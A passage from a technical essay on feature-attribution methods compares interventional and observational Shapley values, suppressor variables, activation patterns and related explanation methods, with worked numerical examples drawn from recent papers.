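Many papers call the interventional version "marginal" and the observational version "conditional". These names refer to how the analyst draws the unknown values, not to marginal and conditional relevance.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. They defined it with the observational function but approximated it with the interventional one, which is much easier to compute. Researchers still disagree about which is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational version as standard, while *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes the interventional version as the more widely used.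 According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for tree-based models, use the interventional function by default, which supports the second description.

For a linear model with weights βⱼ and feature averages μⱼ, the interventional values have a simple form, which Chen and colleagues give as

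φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ).

Correlations between the features do not appear in this formula, and a feature with zero weight always gets zero.

### Credit for a feature the model does not use

Suppose a model has two features, x₁ and x₂, and computes f(x) = x₁. Each feature follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is 0.9. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the model outputs 1. Its average output is 0, so the Shapley values divide a total credit of 1 between the two features.

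| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The functions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The interventional function ignores the correlation, so x₁ keeps its overall average of 0. Under the observational function, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.9. The interventional values are therefore

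φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0,

and the observational values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55 and φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45.

For any correlation ρ, the observational Shapley values are φ₁ = x₁ − ρx₂/2 and φ₂ = ρx₂/2. With ρ = 0.9, x₂ gets 45% of the credit at the point (1, 1), even though the model does not use it. At (0, 1), the output equals its average and both interventional values are zero, but the observational values are −0.45 and 0.45, as if two real effects had cancelled.

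If the correlation were −0.9, x₂ would have an observational value of −0.45 for the same model at the same point (1, 1). Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove the general result that when a model uses only one of two features, the observational value of the other is half the amount by which learning it changes the expected output. The sign can therefore reverse when the data change, even if the model stays the same.

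They also prove that if m features all carry the same information and the model uses one of them, each gets 1/m of the credit. Adding three copies of the only feature a model uses would cut that feature's share from 100% to 25%. Mohseni and colleagues tested this on malware detectors trained on EMBER-2018, a data set of Windows program files. They kept the detectors fixed and added redundant features to the data. Credit moved away from the features the detectors used, closely matching the 1/m formula, while the detectors' accuracy stayed the same.

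One benefit of this dilution is that observational values don't depend on which of several models that agree on the data training returned. For the perfect copies and the models w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, the observational values at the point (1, 1) are ½ and ½ for every w, while the interventional values are w and 1 − w, which are 5 and −4 for w = 5. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that any two models that agree on all real data have the same observational values. For the same reason, observational values can't show which features the chosen formula uses.

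### Three experiments on the choice

Chen and colleagues argue that neither value function is right in general. They call interventional values "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data". They support their argument with three experiments on linear and logistic models.

The first example uses the mortality model, which leaves out body mass index, so the feature's interventional value is zero. When the team included it in an observational explanation, it received credit because it correlates with the other features, and their credit fell. The model and its predictions did not change. An observational explanation thus depends on which unused features the analyst includes.

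In the second experiment, the team trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time, starting from the top. The predicted log odds of default (the scale on which a logistic regression is linear) fell much faster when the ranking used interventional Shapley values.

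This result follows almost directly from the arithmetic. Setting feature j to its average lowers the log odds by βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), which is the feature's interventional value, so no other ranking could lower them faster. The experiment still illustrates why a refused applicant would want interventional values, since changing a feature the model doesn't use cannot change its decision.

The third experiment tested how well Shapley values identify relevant features. The team used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus random noise, so they knew which genes were causal. They then trained a Lasso model and made two rankings of the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. Both rankings did better than chance, which would make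 about 4% of the genes in any part of the list causal. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes at every position in the list.

The Lasso can drop a causal gene that is correlated with one it keeps. The dropped gene gets an interventional value of zero, but an observational value gives it some credit through the kept gene. Non-causal genes gain credit in the same way, but in these data that harm was smaller than the benefit of crediting dropped causal genes. The simulation also had no unmeasured causes. In real patients, such causes can make a non-causal gene correlate with the response.

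The team then replaced the Lasso with Elastic Net, which tends to share weight among correlated genes, and went back to interventional values. This combination recovered more causal genes than the Lasso with interventional values, and did about as well as the Lasso with observational values. Estimating the quantities needed for the observational values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. For this task, changing the model was a much faster way to spread the credit than switching to observational values.

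### The dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi propose that an explanation should satisfy the dummy axiom, which requires zero credit for any feature (a "dummy") that never affects the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. Interventional values satisfy this axiom, but observational values do not. In the worked example, x₂ is a dummy but its observational value is nonzero.

This is consistent with Shapley's result, which guarantees zero credit to a member that contributes nothing to the value function v, whereas the dummy axiom is about the model f. Learning x₂ raises the observational v from 0 to 0.9, so x₂ contributes to v even though f ignores it.

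The problem also arises with simple models and real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a Lasso on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later. The model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. The other seven still had nonzero observational Shapley values. They warn that if fairness rules forbade using a feature, observational values could make a compliant model appear to use it. Chen and colleagues think the same behaviour can be useful, because credit for an excluded attribute could reveal that the model depends on it through proxies. They add that an analyst could also look for proxies by checking ordinary correlations.

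Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional values with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers that somebody enters into the model. Age and blood pressure may influence each other in the body, but a user can type in a different age and leave the blood pressure as it was. The numbers entered are the only causes of the output. To find the effect of fixing some of them, one sets those to the chosen values and draws the rest from their usual distribution, without conditioning on the chosen values:

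E[output ∣ do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)].

This is the interventional value function. The argument needs no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer, and the resulting values are not evidence of causal relevance. (Causal Shapley values, a different method, use assumptions about causes among the features themselves.)

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human movement, and interventional values were more accurate than observational ones in both. They used linear models and took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as each feature's true contribution, where αⱼ is the feature's weight. This is the formula for the interventional value, so the observational values could not have been more accurate. The experiments therefore don't support the causal argument, but I think the argument is sound without them for questions about which features a model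 relies on.

### The off-manifold objection

Computing interventional values requires the model's output for combinations of feature values that may never occur. Researchers call such inputs "off-manifold" because they lie outside the data manifold, the region where real records lie. In an example from Frye and colleagues, keeping some pixels from an image of a handwritten digit and taking the rest from other images produces patterns that do not look like digits. A neural network has not been trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them can be erratic. Interventional values average these outputs with the meaningful ones.

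To measure the effect, they simulated 10,000 records with 20 features each and made 1% of the records outliers. In an ordinary record, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, an outlier-detection model, and it classified every record correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. Interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Observational explanations were wrong much less often.

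The errors arose because the interventional calculation combines features from different records. When one record has hidden value 0 and the other has hidden value 1, the combination is itself an outlier, so the calculation compares the real outlier with artificial ones. The test favours observational values because it grades explanations by how the data arose, much as the loan experiment favours interventional ones. The model also relies on both groups of features, since it has to compare the first five with the other fifteen. But somebody investigating a suspicious record would want to know which readings were out of line, and the interventional values often gave the wrong answer.

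Frye and colleagues also argue that interventional values can hide discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The retrained model's interventional value for sex was zero on average, while its observational values resembled those of the original model. The zero may correctly describe how much the retrained model relies on sex, because the network could have learned to use proxies instead. An auditor who wants to know whether the model treats men and women alike can compare its predictions for the two groups directly.

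Interventional Shapley values can also fail to show how much a model relies on a feature. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier work in which researchers built models that based their decisions on race for every realistic record but behaved differently on unrealistic ones. Because the interventional calculation includes unrealistic records, the researchers could choose the models' behaviour on those records so that race received no credit.

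Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature can have an interventional value of zero on every real record even though the model depends on it. Their example is a function on a ring of points, but two binary features are enough. Let X₁ = X₂, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and let the model be f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Its outputs are 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1), 2 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0). For the real record (1, 1), the interventional function gives v(∅) = 0.5, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1.5 and v({1,2}) = 1. Hence

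φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1.5) = 0.

The value at (0, 0) is also zero, yet changing x₁ changes the output whatever x₂ is.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the values. The shuffled records then include the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the average size of φ₁ in the example rises from 0 to 0.25. They prove that if the average size of a feature's Shapley value is close to zero after this shuffling, dropping the feature changes the model's output little. The result also covers KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm for approximating Shapley values. Shuffling introduces more unrealistic inputs, which makes sense if the question is whether the formula depends on a feature anywhere, but doesn't help someone who cares only about the model's behaviour on real records.

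### Attempts at a compromise

Taufiq and colleagues propose to intervene on the known features but to average only over inputs within a chosen region Z where real data lie:

v(S) = E[f(X) ∣ do(X_S = x_S), X in Z].

Restricting the calculation to Z prevents a model's behaviour outside Z from affecting the explanation, and the reported results suggest that this method is less sensitive to correlations than observational values are. But it also brings back some of the dependence between the features. In the worked example, let Z contain all points where x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 1, which covers about 97% of the data. When only x₂ = 1 is known, x₁ must lie between 0 and 2, and its average there is about 0.72. The unused feature therefore gets a value of 0.36, compared with 0.45 for the observational version. A narrower region would bring its share closer to one half.

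*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unrealistic inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product of the model and the density rather than the model. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables and f(x) = exp(x₁²/2), the density cancels the dependence on x₁. The product depends only on x₂, so x₂ gets all the credit even though the model does not use it.

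### Why observational values do not measure relevance

Observational Shapley values explain the model's output, and their definition does not include the target. They therefore do not measure a feature's relevance to the target, although the phrase "true to the data" suggests that they do. Suppose that Y = X₁ + X₃, where X₃ is independent of the other features, and that a poor model computes f(x) = x₁. The observational value of X₃ is zero, although X₃ is one of the two terms in Y. Conversely, if a model has fitted random noise, the values will assign credit to the noise.

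A better model reduces this problem. Frye and colleagues show that as a model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, its observational v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given only the features in S. They checked this on survey data, using a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and used each forest's accuracy as the value of its subset. The resulting Shapley values agreed with the observational values of the original forest. With few features and a good model, observational values can indicate which features are informative about the target.

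Correlated features remain a problem even when the model is perfect. If Y = X₁ in the worked example, f(x) = x₁ predicts without error, but X₂ still gets 45% of the credit, even though it has only marginal relevance and no conditional or predictive relevance. Observational Shapley values don't measure marginal relevance either. Adding copies of a feature to the data reduces the feature's observational Shapley value, but each copy is as informative about the target as the original was.

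An analyst can avoid dependence on a particular model by defining v(S) as the amount by which the features in S can reduce the lowest achievable risk. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* uses a Shapley value of this kind. Under squared error, v(S) is the variance of the best prediction of Y from the features in S. With Y = X₁ and a correlation of 0.9, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0.9² = 0.81 and v({1,2}) = 1, so the shares are 0.595 and 0.405. These shares describe the data-generating process, but they combine marginal and conditional relevance, so an analyst who saw only the 0.405 could not tell that X₂ was redundant.

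### Estimating the observational values

The observational function also requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, which analysts almost never have. They can instead average the model's output over the records that match the explained case on the known features, but with continuous measurements, often only the case itself matches. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in the explained case is unique, every feature gets an equal share of the credit, whatever the model computes. The first feature in each order identifies the case and takes all the credit, and averaging over the orders makes the shares equal. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Treating similar values as matches helps, but in the diabetes data the scores changed with how similar the values had to be.

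Other methods assume a shape for the distribution or train a second model to estimate it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses networks already trained on many other tables. Gnasso developed confidence intervals for a global version of the observational score, which can show how estimation error grows with correlation. In simulations with 500 records, the 95% intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of trials when the features were independent. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those features fell to 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not fix the problem. Assuming the wrong type of dependence between two features also lowered coverage, to 80% for one and 88% for the other.

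Observational estimates can be more stable than interventional ones. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) computed both kinds repeatedly for fixed models on diabetes data, changing only the random seed. Two runs agreed on the top three features in 83.9% of comparisons for observational values and 77.0% for interventional ones. The interventional runs used random samples of only 100 background records, and larger samples would probably have made them more stable.

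### The choice in recent work

Recent papers mostly accept that observational and interventional Shapley values measure different things. Gnasso shows this with the model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₃, where an unused feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true global score of x₂ is 1.28 with the observational method and 0 with the interventional one. In 60 simulated data sets, x₂ was significant every time with the observational method and 5% of the time with the interventional method, the rate expected from chance. Both methods were correct by their own definitions. The paper is less consistent when it later calls the observational score a valid statement of "model-internal feature use", since the model in this example does not use x₂.

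The choice between the two ways of drawing unknown values can change how features rank on ordinary data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* compared the rankings they produce for a related importance score, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.58 on Californian house prices, where features such as latitude and longitude are strongly correlated, and from 0.80 to 0.82 on insurance data. The paper keeps the interventional version as its default and recommends reporting both versions when features are strongly correlated.

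Mohseni and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that neither version alone can show that a malware detector has learned malicious behaviour, because the features of a program file depend heavily on one another. They would treat SHAP as a limited diagnostic, report it with the data distribution behind it, and check it against expert knowledge.

Users may prefer the version with the least realistic inputs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several kinds of Shapley explanation. They gave the highest ratings for clarity to one that draws each unknown feature separately, which breaks its links to the other unknown features as well as to the known ones. The paper suggests that people find explanations of the model alone easier to follow than ones that involve complex distributions. High ratings for clarity are not evidence that an explanation is correct.

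Gnasso recommends giving a group of features a single score when their correlations are about 0.9 or more. In the worked example, treating x₁ and x₂ as one feature gives the pair a value of 1 under either function. The disagreement disappears as long as the group is independent of the remaining features, but the score no longer shows which feature in the group the model uses.

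## Features that improve a prediction without predicting the target

A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate such patients with the formula

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise.

The carbohydrate variable is the number of grams eaten at breakfast, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. The diabetes variable is 1 for the 15% of patients who have the disease and 0 for the rest, and it doesn't depend on the carbohydrate variable. The noise has a standard deviation of 10.

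With these distributions, a patient with a reading of 130 has an 18% chance of diabetes if the doctor knows nothing about the breakfast. If the patient ate 20 g of carbohydrates, the chance is 99%, because the average reading after that breakfast is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. If the patient ate 100 g, the averages are 125 and 165, and the chance is 0.04%.

Knowing what the patient ate for breakfast doesn't help the doctor without the glucose reading, because the chance of diabetes is 15% whatever the patient ate. Breakfast therefore has no marginal relevance. It also has no causal relevance, because a different breakfast would not change whether the patient has diabetes. But it has conditional and predictive relevance, because the doctor can use it to subtract the part of the reading that comes from food. Breakfast is a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions by cancelling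 noise in another feature. A good model relies on it, so many explanation methods report it as important.

### Conditioning on a common effect

Breakfast and diabetes both raise blood glucose. Causal analysts call a variable with two causes a collider, because two causal arrows meet there. Independent causes generally become dependent among cases that share the same value of the collider, which is called collider bias. For example, among patients with a glucose reading of 130, those who ate little probably have diabetes, since food cannot account for the reading, and those who ate a lot probably don't. In this group a large breakfast goes with a low risk of diabetes, although the two are unrelated in the whole population.

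Martin and Haufe show how it affects Shapley values. They take v(S) to be the probability of diabetes given the features in S, so the values describe the best possible prediction and not a particular model. For a patient with a reading of 130 after 100 g of carbohydrates, v is 0.15 when nothing is known, 0.15 with breakfast alone, 0.177 with glucose alone and 0.0004 with both. The Shapley values are

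φ(breakfast) = ½(0.15 − 0.15) + ½(0.0004 − 0.177) ≈ −0.088

φ(glucose) = ½(0.177 − 0.15) + ½(0.0004 − 0.15) ≈ −0.061.

The Shapley values attribute more of this patient's low risk to breakfast than to glucose. Across the simulated patients, a high carbohydrate intake tends to have a negative Shapley value, and someone who saw only these values could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. That would confuse a feature's contribution to the prediction with its relationship to the disease. The prediction itself is not biased, since this patient's chance of diabetes really is 0.04%.

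Suppressors are probably common in real data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. In photographs, background lighting can help a model correct the appearance of the object it has to recognise.

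### A classifier with a suppressor

In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues used a problem with two features to show that the weights of a linear model can mislead. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that common explanation methods give in a version of this problem (XAI is short for explainable AI). The target y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

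x₁ = y + e₁ and x₂ = e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The suppressor x₂ is independent of the target. The best classifier predicts 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, with

w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂.

The factor α only scales the weights so that their squares sum to 1. Given x₂, the best guess of the noise e₁ is (cs₁/s₂)x₂, and the classifier subtracts this guess from x₁.

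Let s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8. The weights are then 0.703 and −0.711, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. Subtracting the guess reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288, and accuracy rises from 86.8% with x₁ alone to 96.9% with both features.

Now take the input (0, −1). The value x₁ = 0 lies halfway between the two classes, so on its own it leaves the odds even. But x₂ = −1 suggests that the noise in x₁ was also about −1, and hence that y is 1. With both features known, the probability that y is 1 is 99.9%. The classifier's output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is 0.711. The methods give the following scores, the last two of which are for the whole population:

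| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.703 | −0.711 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from (0, 0) | 0 | 0.711 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 0 | 0.711 |
| Observational Shapley values | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Covariance with the output | 0.905 | 0 |

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, whatever the input. LIME's local linear formula has roughly the same weights, up to a common scale, because the model is linear.

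Integrated gradients averages the model's slope with respect to a feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from its baseline value. For a linear model, this gives wⱼ(xⱼ − baselineⱼ). The formula in the paper mistakenly contains squared inputs. If the baseline is the average input, the result equals the interventional Shapley value. Both methods assign all the attribution to the suppressor here because x₁ is at its average.

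With observational Shapley values, the suppressor earns nothing when it comes first. Knowing x₂ changes the expected value of x₁, and the effects of the two features on the output cancel:

v({2}) = αc(s₁/s₂)x₂ − αc(s₁/s₂)x₂ = 0.

When x₂ comes after x₁, however, it raises the expected output from 0 to 0.711. Its average contribution over the two orders is half that increase.

Shuffling x₂ raises the squared error by 2α²c²s₁², or 0.51. The classifier still subtracts an estimate of the noise in x₁, but the estimate is now unrelated to that noise. The classifier's accuracy drops to 80.9%, which is worse than that of a classifier trained without x₂.

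Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, also change the suppressor, x₂. The nearest point on the boundary between the two decisions is about (−0.50, −0.49), so the explanation changes both features by about half a unit, even though changing x₂ in the world would have no effect on the target.

Measuring the data instead of the model still gives credit to the suppressor, x₂, because x₂ improves the best prediction. Let v(S) be the share of the target's variance that the best linear formula can explain with the features in S. It is 0.556 for x₁ alone, 0 for x₂ alone and 0.776 for both, so the Shapley values are 0.67 for x₁ and 0.11 for x₂. Of the scores in the table, only the covariance with the output is zero for x₂.

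### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation method should have the statistical association property. A method has this property if a nonzero score for a feature implies that the feature and the target are statistically dependent:

eⱼ ≠ 0 implies that Xⱼ is not independent of Y,

where eⱼ is the score of feature j, or a score significantly different from zero when there is sampling error. In other words, the method gives credit only to features with marginal relevance. The condition works in one direction, so a method may give an informative feature a score of zero. A method that gave every feature zero would satisfy it.

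The argument for the property is based on how people use explanations. An expert who checks a model against medical knowledge may reject a good model because the explanation highlights a feature known to be unrelated to the disease. A scientist looking for new risk factors may spend an experiment on a suppressor. Someone trying to change the outcome may intervene on a feature that has no effect on it. According to Haufe and colleagues, all these people assume that a high score indicates an association with the target, so a method without the property will sometimes mislead them.

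*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex influences the model's decision may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

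A common test of explanations removes the features with the highest scores and checks whether the model's accuracy falls. Removing a suppressor reduces accuracy, so an explanation that ranks one highly passes the test, even though a suppressor does not predict the target on its own.

The argument is convincing for finding which features are associated with an outcome, but it does not cover every purpose that Haufe and colleagues list. One of their examples of scientific discovery is a disease that depends on a complex interaction between several unknown genetic factors. If the interaction is pure, as in the exclusive-or, no gene is associated with the disease on its own, so a method with the statistical association property would have to give every gene a score of zero. The property isn't strictly necessary for choosing interventions either, since flipping one input of an exclusive-or always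 changes the outcome.

### Whether the model uses the suppressor

One reply is that the model does use the suppressor, so a faithful explanation has to list it. In the example, changing x₂ from −1 to 1 while x₁ stays at 0 reverses the classifier's decision. An engineer needs to know that the classifier depends on x₂, because accuracy will fall to 80.9% if the x₂ sensor starts returning unrelated numbers or if the model is used where the two sources of noise are no longer correlated. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, for instance to remove the others.

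When a feature improves a prediction without predicting the target, it is unclear what "using a feature" means. In the simplest example, X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of Y. The best model is f(x) = x₁ + x₂, which recovers Y exactly and gives the two features equal weights. Yet if something in the world raises X₂ by 1, X₁ falls by 1 and the output stays the same. The output is also statistically independent of X₂.

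The disagreement is about two different changes. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real characteristic from the number entered into the model. Entering a different x₂ while leaving x₁ alone changes the output, but changing the real quantity behind x₂ does not. Reliance concerns the number entered, so by that definition the model relies fully on x₂.

The difference matters in an audit for discrimination. Suppose that x₂ in the classifier is a protected attribute, which affects the measurement x₁ but not the outcome. The best classifier uses the attribute to remove its influence from x₁, so the output is independent of the attribute and satisfies demographic parity. If a classifier uses only x₁, its output has a correlation of 0.53 with the attribute. An auditor who insisted on zero reliance would reject the first classifier and accept the second, which violates demographic parity. Haufe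 and colleagues make a similar point about hiring. If a model gives weight to a protected attribute, an auditor still has to find out whether the model exploits the attribute or removes its influence.

A model can rely substantially on a suppressor even though the suppressor has no marginal relevance, meaning that it does not predict the target on its own. A single score cannot describe both facts, so I think an explanation should report reliance and marginal relevance separately. Most of the proposed remedies instead look for one score that is derived from the model but is zero for suppressors.

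### Activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues proposed the earliest of these remedies in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. The weights of such a model specify how to combine the features to recover the target. The activation pattern describes how each feature varies with the recovered value:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) / Var(f(x)).

Dividing by the variance of the output rescales all the scores equally. For the classifier above, the covariance is 0.905 for x₁. For x₂ it is αcs₁s₂ − αcs₁s₂ = 0, because the contribution through x₁ cancels the direct contribution from x₂.

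The cancellation is exact only if the model has removed all the noise that it could. The cruder model f(x) = x₁ does not rely on x₂, and x₂ is independent of the target, but the covariance of x₂ with the output is cs₁s₂, or about 0.51. The activation pattern therefore gives x₂ a nonzero score. If a penalty on large weights halves the best classifier's weight on x₂, the covariance is 0.18. Activation patterns have the statistical association property for the optimal linear model, but can lose it when the model fits poorly or when training shrinks the weights. Replacing the output with the recorded target would make the score for x₂ zero again, but the score would then no longer depend on the model.

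Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested activation patterns and other methods on 100 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distracting pattern unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could use the upper right corner to remove this pattern from the upper left. The team measured how well each method's scores separated informative pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

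When the signal was strong enough for almost perfect classification, activation patterns scored close to 1, while LIME and permutation importance stayed around 0.6. In one example, permutation importance gave the upper right corner, which contained only the distraction, much higher scores than the lower left, which contained only signal. The test grades every method by marginal relevance, so permutation importance's low score is not evidence that it misreports the model.

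### Additive models and pure interactions

Activation patterns originally required a linear model. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends them to generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the curves' heights to make a prediction. A curve that isn't flat shows only that the model relies on the feature, which may be a suppressor. Being able to look at the curves therefore doesn't make these models as easy to interpret as many analysts think.

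The PatternGAM method replaces the feature in the covariance formula with the height of its curve. The curves can have arbitrary scales, which makes these covariances hard to compare, so PatternGAM also fits a logistic regression for each feature, with the height of its curve as the only input, and uses the coefficient to rescale the curve. If the feature is independent of the target, the coefficient is zero apart from sampling error, and the rescaled curve is flat.

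Clark and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts deaths among patients in MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. The full model didn't use some features that predicted death on their own, and it used others that were uninformative. Still others were somewhat informative, but the model used them in the opposite direction, so a doctor who looked at the original curve would get the sign of the association wrong.

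Rescaling doesn't change the shape of a curve, so the method can miss an association of a different shape. For example, if the model's curve for a feature is a straight line, but the risk of death is equally high at both extremes of that feature, the coefficient can be zero even though the feature is informative.

Methods that examine one feature at a time also miss pure interactions. When the target is the exclusive-or of two inputs, each input has zero covariance with a perfect model's output, so both activation patterns are zero. PatternGAM can score a pair of features if the additive model includes a joint term for them, but someone has to choose the right pair.

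Martin and Haufe make the same objection with a simpler example, the product Y = X₁X₂ of two fair coin tosses coded 0 and 1. They state that neither toss has any importance alone, but with this coding Y is 1 half of the time when X₁ = 1 and never when X₁ = 0. X₁ therefore has marginal relevance, and a one-feature method would detect it. Their statement would be true if the tosses were coded −1 and 1, because the product would then be 1 half of the time whatever X₁ is.

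### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) calculates activation patterns separately for each prediction. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model near the case to be explained, such as the one LIME produces. It then weights each training record by its closeness to that case and computes the weighted covariance between each feature and the approximation's output. The method uses this output rather than the recorded target because covariance with the target would describe the task instead of the model.

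They illustrate the method with an exclusive-or that includes a suppressor. Let s₁, s₂ and d be independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The features are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d,

and the target is the sign of s₁s₂. The best model recovers s₁s₂ by computing (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the slopes of this product are 1, 2 and 1, so the gradient credits the suppressor x₃. The covariance of x₃ with the linear approximation x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ is Var(d) × (1 − 2 + 1) = 0. The scores from PatternLocal are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0.

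In this example, x₁ and x₂ are also individually independent of the target, because the sign of s₁ is useless without the sign of s₂. PatternLocal gives both features nonzero scores, so it does not have the statistical association property as Haufe and colleagues define it. Its scores are still better than zeros for all three features, since the target depends on the signals in x₁ and x₂.

The derivation gives x₃ a score of zero because it uses covariances from the whole population, even though the method gives nearby records more weight. Suppose s₁, s₂ and d each have variance 1 and the weights follow a normal curve around the case with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are then in the ratio 7 : 11 : 2, so the suppressor's score is no longer zero. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the ratio returns to the original 1 : 2 : 1. An analyst therefore has to choose between a small neighbourhood,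 which describes the model's behaviour near the case, and a large one, which brings the suppressor's score towards zero.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of images in which a model has to recognise geometric shapes against noisy backgrounds. PatternLocal located the shapes better than the other explanation methods when the task was nonlinear. But when the shapes could move and rotate against a background of correlated noise, simple edge detectors, which don't use the model, did about as well or better.

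PatternLocal's results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions. Its scores had an average distance of 0.166 from the true lesions, where 0 is perfect. LIME averaged 0.171, and all the other methods did better than both, with integrated gradients the best at 0.101. PatternLocal came first only when the comparison was restricted to image regions with scores above 0.9. The team had also tuned the methods' settings on images for which it knew the right answers. Users with a real model don't have those answers, and PatternLocal has more settings to tune than LIME.

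### Whitening the features

Suppression requires correlated features, so another idea is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening does this by replacing the features with uncorrelated combinations of them that have equal variance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tested four whitening methods and a related technique, partial regression, on small XAI-TRIS images, using three types of model and 16 explanation methods.

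Three of the whitening methods raised average performance on correlated backgrounds almost to the level on uncorrelated ones. The benefit varied considerably between explanation methods and models. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, helped less.

Clark and colleagues also analysed the two-feature classifier, and there the ranking was different. Partial regression was the only technique that reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. It replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict linearly. With the numbers used above, the new features are

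x₁ − 1.012x₂ and x₂ − 0.281x₁.

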